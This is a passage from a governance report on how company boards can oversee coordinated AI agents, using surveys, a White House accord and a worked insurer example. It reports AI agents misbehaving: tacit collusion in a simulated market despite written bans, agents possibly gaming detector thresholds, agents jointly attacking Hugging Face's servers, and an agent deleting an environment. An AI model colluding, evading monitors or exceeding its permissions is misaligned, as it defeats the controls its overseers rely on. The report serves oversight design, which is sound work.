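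KPMG found a similar gap between sponsoring AI and being accountable for it. In its second-quarter survey, 75 per cent of leaders said their chief executive actively owned AI as a strategic priority, but only 24 per cent named the chief executive or executive committee as ultimately accountable for decisions informed by AI. Another 29 per cent named a particular senior executive. Among organisations with clear accountability, 14 per cent reported an established return on investment, compared with 4 per cent of those without it. KPMG presents this as a reason to make accountability clear, but companies whose AI already earns a return have also had more time to decide who is accountable for it, and return on investment is a weak indicator of safety.

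The same problem affects A&O Shearman's claim in *The Board's Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026) that mature governance is the "critical differentiator" between companies that benefit from AI and those that struggle. The law firm cites KPMG's finding that over 80 per cent of "AI leaders" have governance for managing AI risk at scale, including board attention. But KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q1 2026* (2026) defines these leaders, about 11 per cent of its sample, partly by how well they coordinate AI across the business. Companies that coordinate AI well are likely to have more governance, and A&O Shearman gives no figure for companies outside this group.

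| Survey | Who answered | Wording that matters |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, June 2026 | 2,000 technology executives in 33 countries and territories | AI systems they "do not fully control" |
| IBM, October 2026 | 3,221 executives in eight countries | An incident reached the "board or C-suite" |
| KPMG, first quarter of 2026 | 2,110 senior leaders in 20 countries and territories | "Advancing toward" systems of several agents |
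| KPMG, second quarter of 2026 | 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries and territories | The chief executive "actively owns" AI |

IBM sells AI and consulting, and KPMG's second-quarter report has a chapter called "How KPMG can help". Both firms gain when executives conclude that their own companies' governance is inadequate. This interest doesn't make the numbers false, but the sponsor chooses the questions and the headline. The surveys are decent evidence of what managers believe and which structures they say they have, but not of whether the structures work or whether a board's attention prevents losses.

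### Is coordination too rare to matter?

Few companies seem to be building the chains that the argument is about. In their talks with industry, Reid and colleagues found that deliberate coordination was rare in mid-2026, and they had seen none that spanned several business functions. Even customer-facing systems with several agents mostly pass a query from one agent to the next. Often only one agent is active at a time, and it gets the whole original request, so there is little room for misunderstanding.

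KPMG's figures seem to contradict this. *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026), KPMG's press release about its first-quarter survey, reported that 27 per cent of companies were "orchestrating multiple agents across their business". The full report gives a similar figure, 26 per cent, for organisations "advancing toward multi-agent or coordinated AI systems". If both figures describe roughly the same group, many of those companies may be planning such systems or running a few coding agents in parallel. The samples also differ. KPMG surveyed leaders of organisations with at least $100 million in annual revenue, according to TechInformed, while Reid and colleagues thank just ten people for telling them about industry practice. Ten people can't represent a whole economy, but Reid and colleagues could ask them what they meant, so their finding is probably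 closer to the truth about deliberate links between departments.

However, companies can end up with coordination they didn't design. ServiceNow's agents could find each other by default, and Bill Lewis, a non-executive director writing in Board Agenda, warns that suppliers now add agents to software that companies already use. According to Google documentation he cites, an agent's owner can share it within the organisation without an administrator's prior approval, unless an administrator changes the setting. Use of agents is also growing. In KPMG's second-quarter survey, 28 per cent of leaders reported significant adoption of agents by their employees, up from 25 per cent a quarter earlier, though that figure doesn't show how many of the agents are connected.

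The objection is right for many companies today. If a company's agents only draft emails and summarise meetings, its directors have more important matters to discuss. The company still needs to know when that changes, so it could require an executive's approval before anyone connects agents in two departments. This rule is easy to introduce before any agents are chained together, but once three departments depend on a chain, any change to it will interrupt their work.

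### Are these just access-control errors?

Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls for the Kiro outage, and many other failures may have equally ordinary causes. In *The AI risk that few organizations are governing*, Raj Sharma (2026) writes that the biggest failures he sees rarely come from the AI models themselves, and more often come from weak data or incomplete controls. Sharma gives no counts, and he is a managing partner at EY, which sells advice on such controls. But if he is right, the remedy is mostly competent engineering, and a board can add little to it.

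A company can check whether this applies to a particular failure by asking whether the loss would still have happened if every agent had exactly the permissions its job required. With Kiro, it probably wouldn't have, because an agent repairing a spending dashboard doesn't need permission to delete the whole environment. But the false supplier would still have got its money, and the bank would still have lent against altered payslips. Someone has to redesign those processes, and an engineer who controls one agent can't do it alone.

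Even an ordinary error may go unfixed unless someone senior orders the repair. The auditors at Barings knew that Leeson shouldn't run both trading and settlement, but they couldn't impose the change on a manager who seemed to be making the bank large profits. So a board can leave access errors to engineers as long as it hears about serious ones that executives have decided not to fix.

### Do boards have the time and knowledge?

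Directors' own answers suggest that boards talk about AI more than they measure it. In NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025), from the National Association of Corporate Directors, an American membership body, more than 62 per cent of directors said their board set aside time for the full board to discuss AI. But a table from the same survey in NACD's *Governance Surveys*, based on 146 responses, shows much less follow-through:

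| What the board or company had done | Share |
|---|---|
| Put AI oversight into committee charters | 27% |
| Audited where the company uses AI | 23% |
| Set up an education plan on AI for directors | 18% |
| Set metrics for management's reports | 6% |

The last figure is nine of the 146 respondents. These answers are more than a year old, and boards may have improved since. But NACD's *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2026) found that fewer than half of boards had reviewed how AI and other new technology would affect their staffing plans.

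Many boards also know little about AI. In a McKinsey survey, 66 per cent of directors said their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" with AI, according to a news report quoted on a blog by Currier. It isn't clear how many directors McKinsey asked.

But directors can decide how much money agents may lend without a person's approval even if they don't know how a language model works, just as they already set limits on trading and borrowing without being traders. Recognising an uninformative report is harder. A director who knows little about agents might be satisfied to read that every agent passed its access review, even though the three agents that paid the false supplier had passed one too. So the objection holds for boards that get poor reports and have nobody to explain them.

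Time is less of a problem. For a board that meets six times a year for five hours, an hour a year on coordination risk would take about 3 per cent of its meeting time. For a company with two or three important chains of agents, one good discussion of their limits and the audit results would probably do more than six brief updates, although Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting*, from another consultancy, implies that AI should be on every agenda.

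Agents also act much faster than boards can meet. On 11 July, less than a day passed between one agent discovering how to read Hugging Face's files and another running commands on its servers. No board could have intervened in time, but a board can decide beforehand who may stop the agents and which actions have to wait for a person. Rohan Sharma, in *From systems of record to systems of trust*, wants boards to insist on such pause points for high-stakes actions and accepts that they will slow the agents.

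### What if every risk goes to the board?

A company could also send its board so many reports that directors miss the serious ones. If it has 50 processes that use agents, and each has one incident a month, reporting every incident would give the board 600 reports a year. Reading them at five minutes each would take 50 hours, but the board meets for only 30 hours a year.

IBM's October survey may support this objection. If four in five large organisations really do have an AI incident reach the top every year, and most of them then leave their policies unchanged, some may be escalating too much. A&O Shearman warns businesses against "impractical, resource-heavy governance" and counts moving too slowly among their biggest risks. The firm advises companies on new AI projects, so it has some interest in that view, but useless approval steps do cost money, and staff learn to work around them.

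A company can avoid most of this by being clear about what it wants from the board:

- **Deciding** means that management can't go ahead without the board's agreement.
- **Overseeing** means that management decides, while the board regularly checks the results and can demand changes.
- **Being informed** means that the board learns of an event by a set deadline, without having to approve the response.

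Chatterjee suggests sorting agents' actions by how serious their consequences are and how easily the company can reverse them. For coordination risk, it also matters whether a chain of actions crosses departments, because a problem inside one department already has a manager responsible for it.

| Coordination risk | Who acts | What the board does |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents misunderstand each other and book the wrong flight | The team that runs them | Nothing, unless the losses add up |
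| Agents' narrow permissions combine, as with the false supplier | The executive who owns the process | Oversees, using internal audit's tests |
| A checker agent misses the same errors as the maker in an important process | The executive who owns the process | Oversees, using the measured miss rate |
| Agents could together commit large sums or do lasting harm without a person's approval | Executives, within the board's limit | Decides whether to allow it and sets the limit |
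| Agents jointly attack an outsider or take control of a system | Response staff stop them, and executives decide when to restart | Is informed at once, then oversees the restart |

Only one of the five rows needs a board decision, and a company might face that decision a few times a year. Being informed also matters, because directors who knowingly ignore a warning may breach their legal duty of oversight.

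Small losses that repeat are the hardest risks to place. A single credit increase based on an altered payslip is worth about S$1,500, which puts it in the same category as the wrong flight. At S$180,000 a month, the bank would extend more than S$2 million of credit a year on false information, and the board should be overseeing the process. Staff who report each case separately may never notice that the combined risk has moved up the table, so somebody has to add the cases together before deciding who needs to know.

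## Committees, thresholds and reports that a company can use

Someone has to add up small losses like those from the bank's altered payslips, someone else has to question the total, and a third party has to check that both are doing their jobs. Many companies divide this work according to the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model, last revised in 2020.

- The first line runs a process and manages its risks. For AI agents, this means the business department that uses them and the engineers who keep them running.
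- The second line consists of specialists, such as risk and compliance staff, who advise the first line and challenge its decisions.
- The third line is internal audit, which tests the work of the other two.

Management is responsible for the first two lines, and under the model, one team can do both jobs. The board oversees all three lines, and only the third, internal audit, has to be independent of management.

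An agent belongs to the line whose work it does. An agent that pays insurance claims is in the first line, one that helps risk staff find unusual payments is in the second, and one that helps auditors review files is in the third. The person who uses the agent remains responsible for the work.

### How the three lines merge

A company could easily build all three of these agents on the same model, since it already has a contract with the supplier. The lines would still have separate managers and budgets, but their agents would tend to miss the same bad payments. The lines can also lose their independence if the risk team's agent reads the claims agent's summaries instead of the original files, or if one engineer can rewrite the instructions of all three agents.

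A company can check for this problem by asking what would happen if the supplier changed its model overnight. If payments, monitoring and audit tests would all behave differently, the company has only one line of defence for some purposes.

Keeping AI out of the second and third lines altogether would be expensive, and the second line benefits from an agent that can read every payment. Internal audit needs to check far fewer payments. If auditors personally check 300 randomly chosen payments against the original records and find no errors, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. With 60 payments, they could only be that confident that the rate is below about 5 per cent. At twenty minutes each, 300 checks take 100 hours, which is manageable for a large company every quarter.

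### Where oversight can sit

A board can oversee coordination risk itself or delegate that oversight to a committee. Below the board, a council of executives can handle disputes between departments. The table gives company examples of each structure, including some cautionary ones.

| Place | Gain | Cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | Every director hears the same facts, and the board can set limits at once | Little time, and nobody in particular follows up | Blue Bell, which had no committee for food safety |
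| Audit committee | It already hears from internal audit and chases overdue repairs | Financial reporting fills much of its agenda | AmSouth, whose committee reviewed money-laundering controls every quarter |
| Risk committee | It can weigh agents against the company's other risks | Many companies outside finance don't have one | Large American banks, which must have one |
| Technology or safety committee | Its members can recognise a weak technical answer | It may know little about the business process, or focus on new products | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |
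| Executive council | It can meet within hours and change a process | Its members may have approved the agents themselves | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |

For most companies, the audit or risk committee seems the best choice to oversee coordination risk, with an executive council below it. A technology committee makes more sense if agents are the company's main product. Splitting oversight between committees, as SolarWinds did with cybersecurity, is risky unless one of them has to report on the whole risk.

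The Boeing case suggests that the committee's charter matters more than its name. The charter should explicitly mention coordination risk and cover pilots and internal tests as well as the kind of release that OpenAI's committee decides on. It should also state what the committee may order when it learns of a problem.

### The White House accord

Six AI companies have promised to set up something close to the three lines, with a board committee on top. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes its four layers:

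1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure that the company acts on them.

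The accord is voluntary, creates no penalties, and gives no federal agency the job of supervising the companies. It also leaves open who counts as independent, what the auditor must test, whether anyone will publish the results, and what the committee must do if the auditor finds a serious problem. National Law Review considers these omissions understandable in a short document but also the accord's main weakness. The last omission is the most serious for a board, because people can ignore a finding they don't have to act on, as happened at Barings.

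Several other technology executives, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Critics objected mainly to the loose wording. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* quotes Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, who called the accord "deeply unimpressive" because companies can define safety for themselves and face no consequences. A former official who negotiated binding agreements for the US committee that reviews foreign investments points out in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. The word "will" appears just once, where they promise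 to meet regularly and develop standards.

This wording could also weaken the one existing route to enforcement. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, points out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken public promise as deception. But it is harder to show that a company broke a promise when it only said what companies should do. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, wants the auditors to report to a federal agency, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). That would also help with the problem that the company otherwise chooses and pays its own auditors.

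Accounts of the accord differ on whether the companies agreed to embed outside experts. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, writes that they did, and that these experts could blow the whistle. Lawyers' summaries mention only an external auditor or evaluator, who might visit once a year. The two commitments are easy to confuse because OpenAI's chief executive had separately promised embedded evaluators earlier that month.

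### What the signatories have agreed since

In October, Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. One of its leaders is Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

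On 3 December, members of the task force met representatives of all six companies and set dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists from a White House statement:

| Step | Date | How firm the wording is |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" |
| Announce a process for introducing internal controls | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" |
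| Have minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | The companies "committed" |
| Hold a meeting of the board committee | 31 January 2027 | The companies "will aim to" |

These dates are an improvement because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor. The order is a little odd, since the auditors could start a month before the standards they are supposed to test are due. The commitment on the board committee is the weakest of the four, because one meeting would satisfy it, even if the committee only heard a presentation and changed nothing.

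The accord could also affect companies that didn't sign it. It refers to companies "training and deploying frontier models", and Crowell & Moring note that many more companies deploy such models than train them. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) adds that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies outside the agreement. That is plausible in a customer's negligence suit, but the commitments would matter less under Delaware's duty of oversight, because failing to copy Google's committee isn't bad faith.

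An insurer or retailer that copies the accord will still have to add its own provisions for coordination risk. The four layers concern how models behave, so a company could pass an audit of every model while its agents pay a fake supplier.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual safety audits from 2028, whereas the accord's signatories could drop their audits without breaking any law. Annual audits also make it possible to check whether the previous year's problems remain. The December dates cover hiring an auditor but not how often audits should be repeated.

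The accord can take effect at least a year sooner, and companies could use that time to learn which tests are useful. But Crowell & Moring see no support in the accord for turning its steps into law immediately. The accord says only that this may make sense "over time". They also note that California has passed laws creating a process to validate AI auditors, and that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill whose requirements include independent evaluation.

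A compulsory audit can still be a poor one, as the external audit of Barings' Singapore subsidiary was. Because Illinois is responding to the dangers of powerful models, a company that only buys agents shouldn't expect the law to produce an audit of how those agents work together in its claims department.

### Written prohibitions and enforced penalties

When a board prohibits agents from doing something, it has to choose between putting the rule in the agents' instructions and having other software enforce it. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a simulated market.

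Two agents played competing firms that could each make the same two products. Every round, each agent chose how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as its total supply rose, a setup economists call a Cournot market. The researchers modelled the market on an earlier study, in which the price was 100 minus half the total output, so 60 units sold at 70 each and 80 units at 60. The agents' job was to maximise profit. They couldn't send each other messages, but they could see up to 30 past rounds of prices, quantities and profits. Firms in this position can collude without talking if each leaves one product mostly to the other.

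The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three sets of rules. In the first, nothing restrained the agents. In the second, their instructions banned collusion and dividing the market. In the third, one program monitored the market for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product, and a second program applied penalties. A firm first got a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally a suspension from selling. It could return to good standing by competing again. Neither program used a language model.

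| Rules | Average collusion (0 to 4) | Strong or severe collusion | Severe collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 71.1% of runs | 50.0% of runs |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Enforced penalties | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made almost no difference on average, but its effect varied by model. Agent pairs built on Grok-4 Fast colluded less under the ban (from 3.20 to 2.40), while pairs built on GPT-5 Mini colluded more (from 2.93 to 3.60). Penalties reduced collusion in all six model combinations. Pairing models from different companies did not reliably prevent collusion, which is more evidence against relying on a second vendor as a safeguard.

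Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the effect with a simple condition. Penalties should deter a purely selfish agent if

*p × S ≥ extra profit from colluding*

where *p* is the chance that the evidence leads to a penalty and *S* is the expected cost of that penalty. If collusion earns an extra $100 a round and the software acts on it half the time, the penalty has to cost at least $200. Doubling the chance of detection would allow the company to halve the penalty.

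The threat of penalties wasn't enough on its own. The software took some action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, a combined average of about eight per run. It suspended firms only 12 times, because the rules required a sustained pattern first and blocked 244 other requests for suspension. So a company has to keep enforcement running even after the agents seem to have learned the rule.

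There are good reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. The researchers tested their own framework, and the program that issued fines used some of the same measures of collusion that they used to score the results, so the agents may partly have learned to stay below the thresholds. In the penalty runs, the agents also got a notice every round with their current status and advice on how to recover. Some of the improvement may come from this regular feedback, which the agents with the written ban didn't get. The researchers acknowledge that agents could game fixed thresholds and that a market with two firms leaves out a great deal.

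Fines are the part least likely to carry over to a company. The agents in the experiment had profits to lose, but an agent that pays invoices has none, so fining it would have no effect. During the Hugging Face attack, some agents even gave up their own chance of success to help the group. Inside a company, software has to enforce the rules by refusing the action, removing a permission or sending the case to a person. These methods work whether or not penalties influence the agent.

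The result for the written ban applies better to businesses, which shouldn't assume that agents will obey a written instruction that conflicts with their goal. The detector is also worth copying because it checked the combined result of the agents' actions, which checks on individual agents would have missed.

### An insurer with claims agents: the inventory

The insurer in this example is invented, as are all its limits, deadlines and results. Most of its methods have precedents. Singapore's financial regulator expects an inventory and a board-approved risk appetite, Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to stop a workflow, and OpenAI has deadlines for escalating alerts.

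The company insures homes. Its inventory has one entry for each chain of agents:

| Chain | Agents | What it may do without a person | Records it changes | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash claims | Intake, damage, payment | Pay up to $2,000 | Claim file, payment list | Head of claims |
| Repairs | Intake, damage, booking | Hire a builder for up to $2,000 | Claim file, builders' calendar | Head of repairs |
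| Letters | Intake, letter | Send standard replies | Claim file | Head of customer service |

The inventory shows a overlap that each owner could miss: the cash and repair chains share the intake and damage agents, and both act on the same claim file. Suppose a storm damages a roof and the damage agent estimates the repair at $1,900. The payment agent sends the customer $1,900, and the booking agent hires a builder for $1,900 to do the repair. The insurer has then paid twice for the same damage, even though both chains stayed within their limits.

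### A limit that covers all the agents together

The board therefore approves a written limit for the agents as a group. Without a person's approval, they may not:

- commit more than $2,500 on one claim, counting cash and repairs together;
- commit more than $700,000 in a week across all claims;
- refuse a claim.

The chief operating officer also requires her consent before anyone connects another agent to these chains. Ordinary software enforces the spending limits by adding up payments and bookings before each new one goes through. The roof repair would bring the total for that claim to $3,800, so the software stops the booking and sends it to a claims handler.

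In a normal week, the agents settle 600 claims at an average of $900, or $540,000. After a big storm, they might settle 400 a day and reach the weekly limit in about two days. The remaining customers would then have to wait for a person to settle their claims, when many of them need money quickly. It's better for the board to decide how to handle this before a storm. It could agree to double the limit for two weeks after a declared storm, provided that staff check more of the payments.

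### What triggers an escalation

The limit doesn't catch every double payment. If the damage is $1,100, paying twice comes to $2,200, which is within the limit. The insurer can't ban cash and repairs on the same claim, because a customer may properly get a builder for the roof and cash for a ruined carpet. Instead, software lists the claims that have both every night, a claims handler checks them for duplicates, and the insurer adds up the suspected errors by cause.

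| Trigger | Who must hear | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| An agent exceeds its permissions or breaks into another system | Chief operating officer and the chair of the audit and risk committee | One hour for the officer, the same day for the chair |
| Suspected errors with one cause exceed $20,000 in a week | Chief operating officer | Four hours |
| A claim waits between agents for half the time the law allows | Head of claims | Same day |
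| Reviewers catch fewer than 80 of the last 100 planted errors | Chief operating officer | Next working day |
| Losses from one cause exceed $250,000 in a quarter | Audit and risk committee | Next meeting |
| An executive decides not to fix a serious audit finding | Audit and risk committee | Next meeting |

The size of the loss determines who is told, so nobody has to decide whether duplicate payments are an "AI incident". Twenty duplicates of $1,100 in a week add up to $22,000, and the chief operating officer hears within four hours of the total passing $20,000. If she does nothing and the duplicates continue at that rate for a quarter, the loss reaches $286,000 and the committee receives a report.

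The thresholds are guesses at first. If the $20,000 trigger goes off every week for harmless reasons, people will stop taking it seriously, so the insurer should raise it or improve the nightly list. The insurer should record why it made the change, because a manager could also raise a threshold to avoid an awkward conversation.

### One page for the committee

Every quarter, the committee gets one page with six figures:

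| Indicator | Latest quarter | Limit or target |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum committed in a week without a person | $655,000 | At most $700,000 |
| Connections in the logs that are missing from the inventory | 3 | 0 |
| Planted errors that reviewers caught | 82 of 100 | At least 90 |
| Wrong settlements in a random sample checked by people | 6 of 300 | At most 3 |
| Longest time from the first sign of a problem to someone who could stop the chain | 31 hours | At most 4 hours |
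| Serious audit findings past their deadline | 1 | 0 |

Risk staff supply the first, second and fifth figures from the logs, and internal audit supplies the others. The page also lists the people who can stop each chain. It has no overall score, because averaging the figures could let the acceptable weekly total mask the 31 hours.

A director doesn't need technical knowledge to ask what the three missing connections allow the agents to do, or who was on duty during those 31 hours. The agents settle about 7,800 claims a quarter, so the sample's error rate of 2 per cent suggests about 156 wrong settlements. With a sample of 300, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 335. Even 60 would be enough reason to ask what the errors have in common, especially since reviewers are missing almost a fifth of the planted errors.

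### Who can stop the chain

At the insurer, the duty claims manager may stop any of the three chains without asking anyone. An on-call engineer then withdraws the agents' permission to pay, hire builders or send letters. The manager and the engineer each have a named deputy on every shift, including weekends. Only the chief operating officer can approve a restart, and if the agents exceeded their permissions, she must first tell the committee's chair what has changed.

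Stopping only the payment agent would be a mistake, because the booking agent could go on hiring builders. But stopping everything leaves people to settle 600 claims a week. At twenty minutes each, that's 200 hours of work, which takes between five and six full-time employees. If the insurer doesn't have those employees, the duty manager will hesitate to use her authority, however clearly the policy grants it. The insurer can test whether it has enough staff by stopping the chains for a day twice a year, without warning the claims department, and counting the claims still waiting the next morning.
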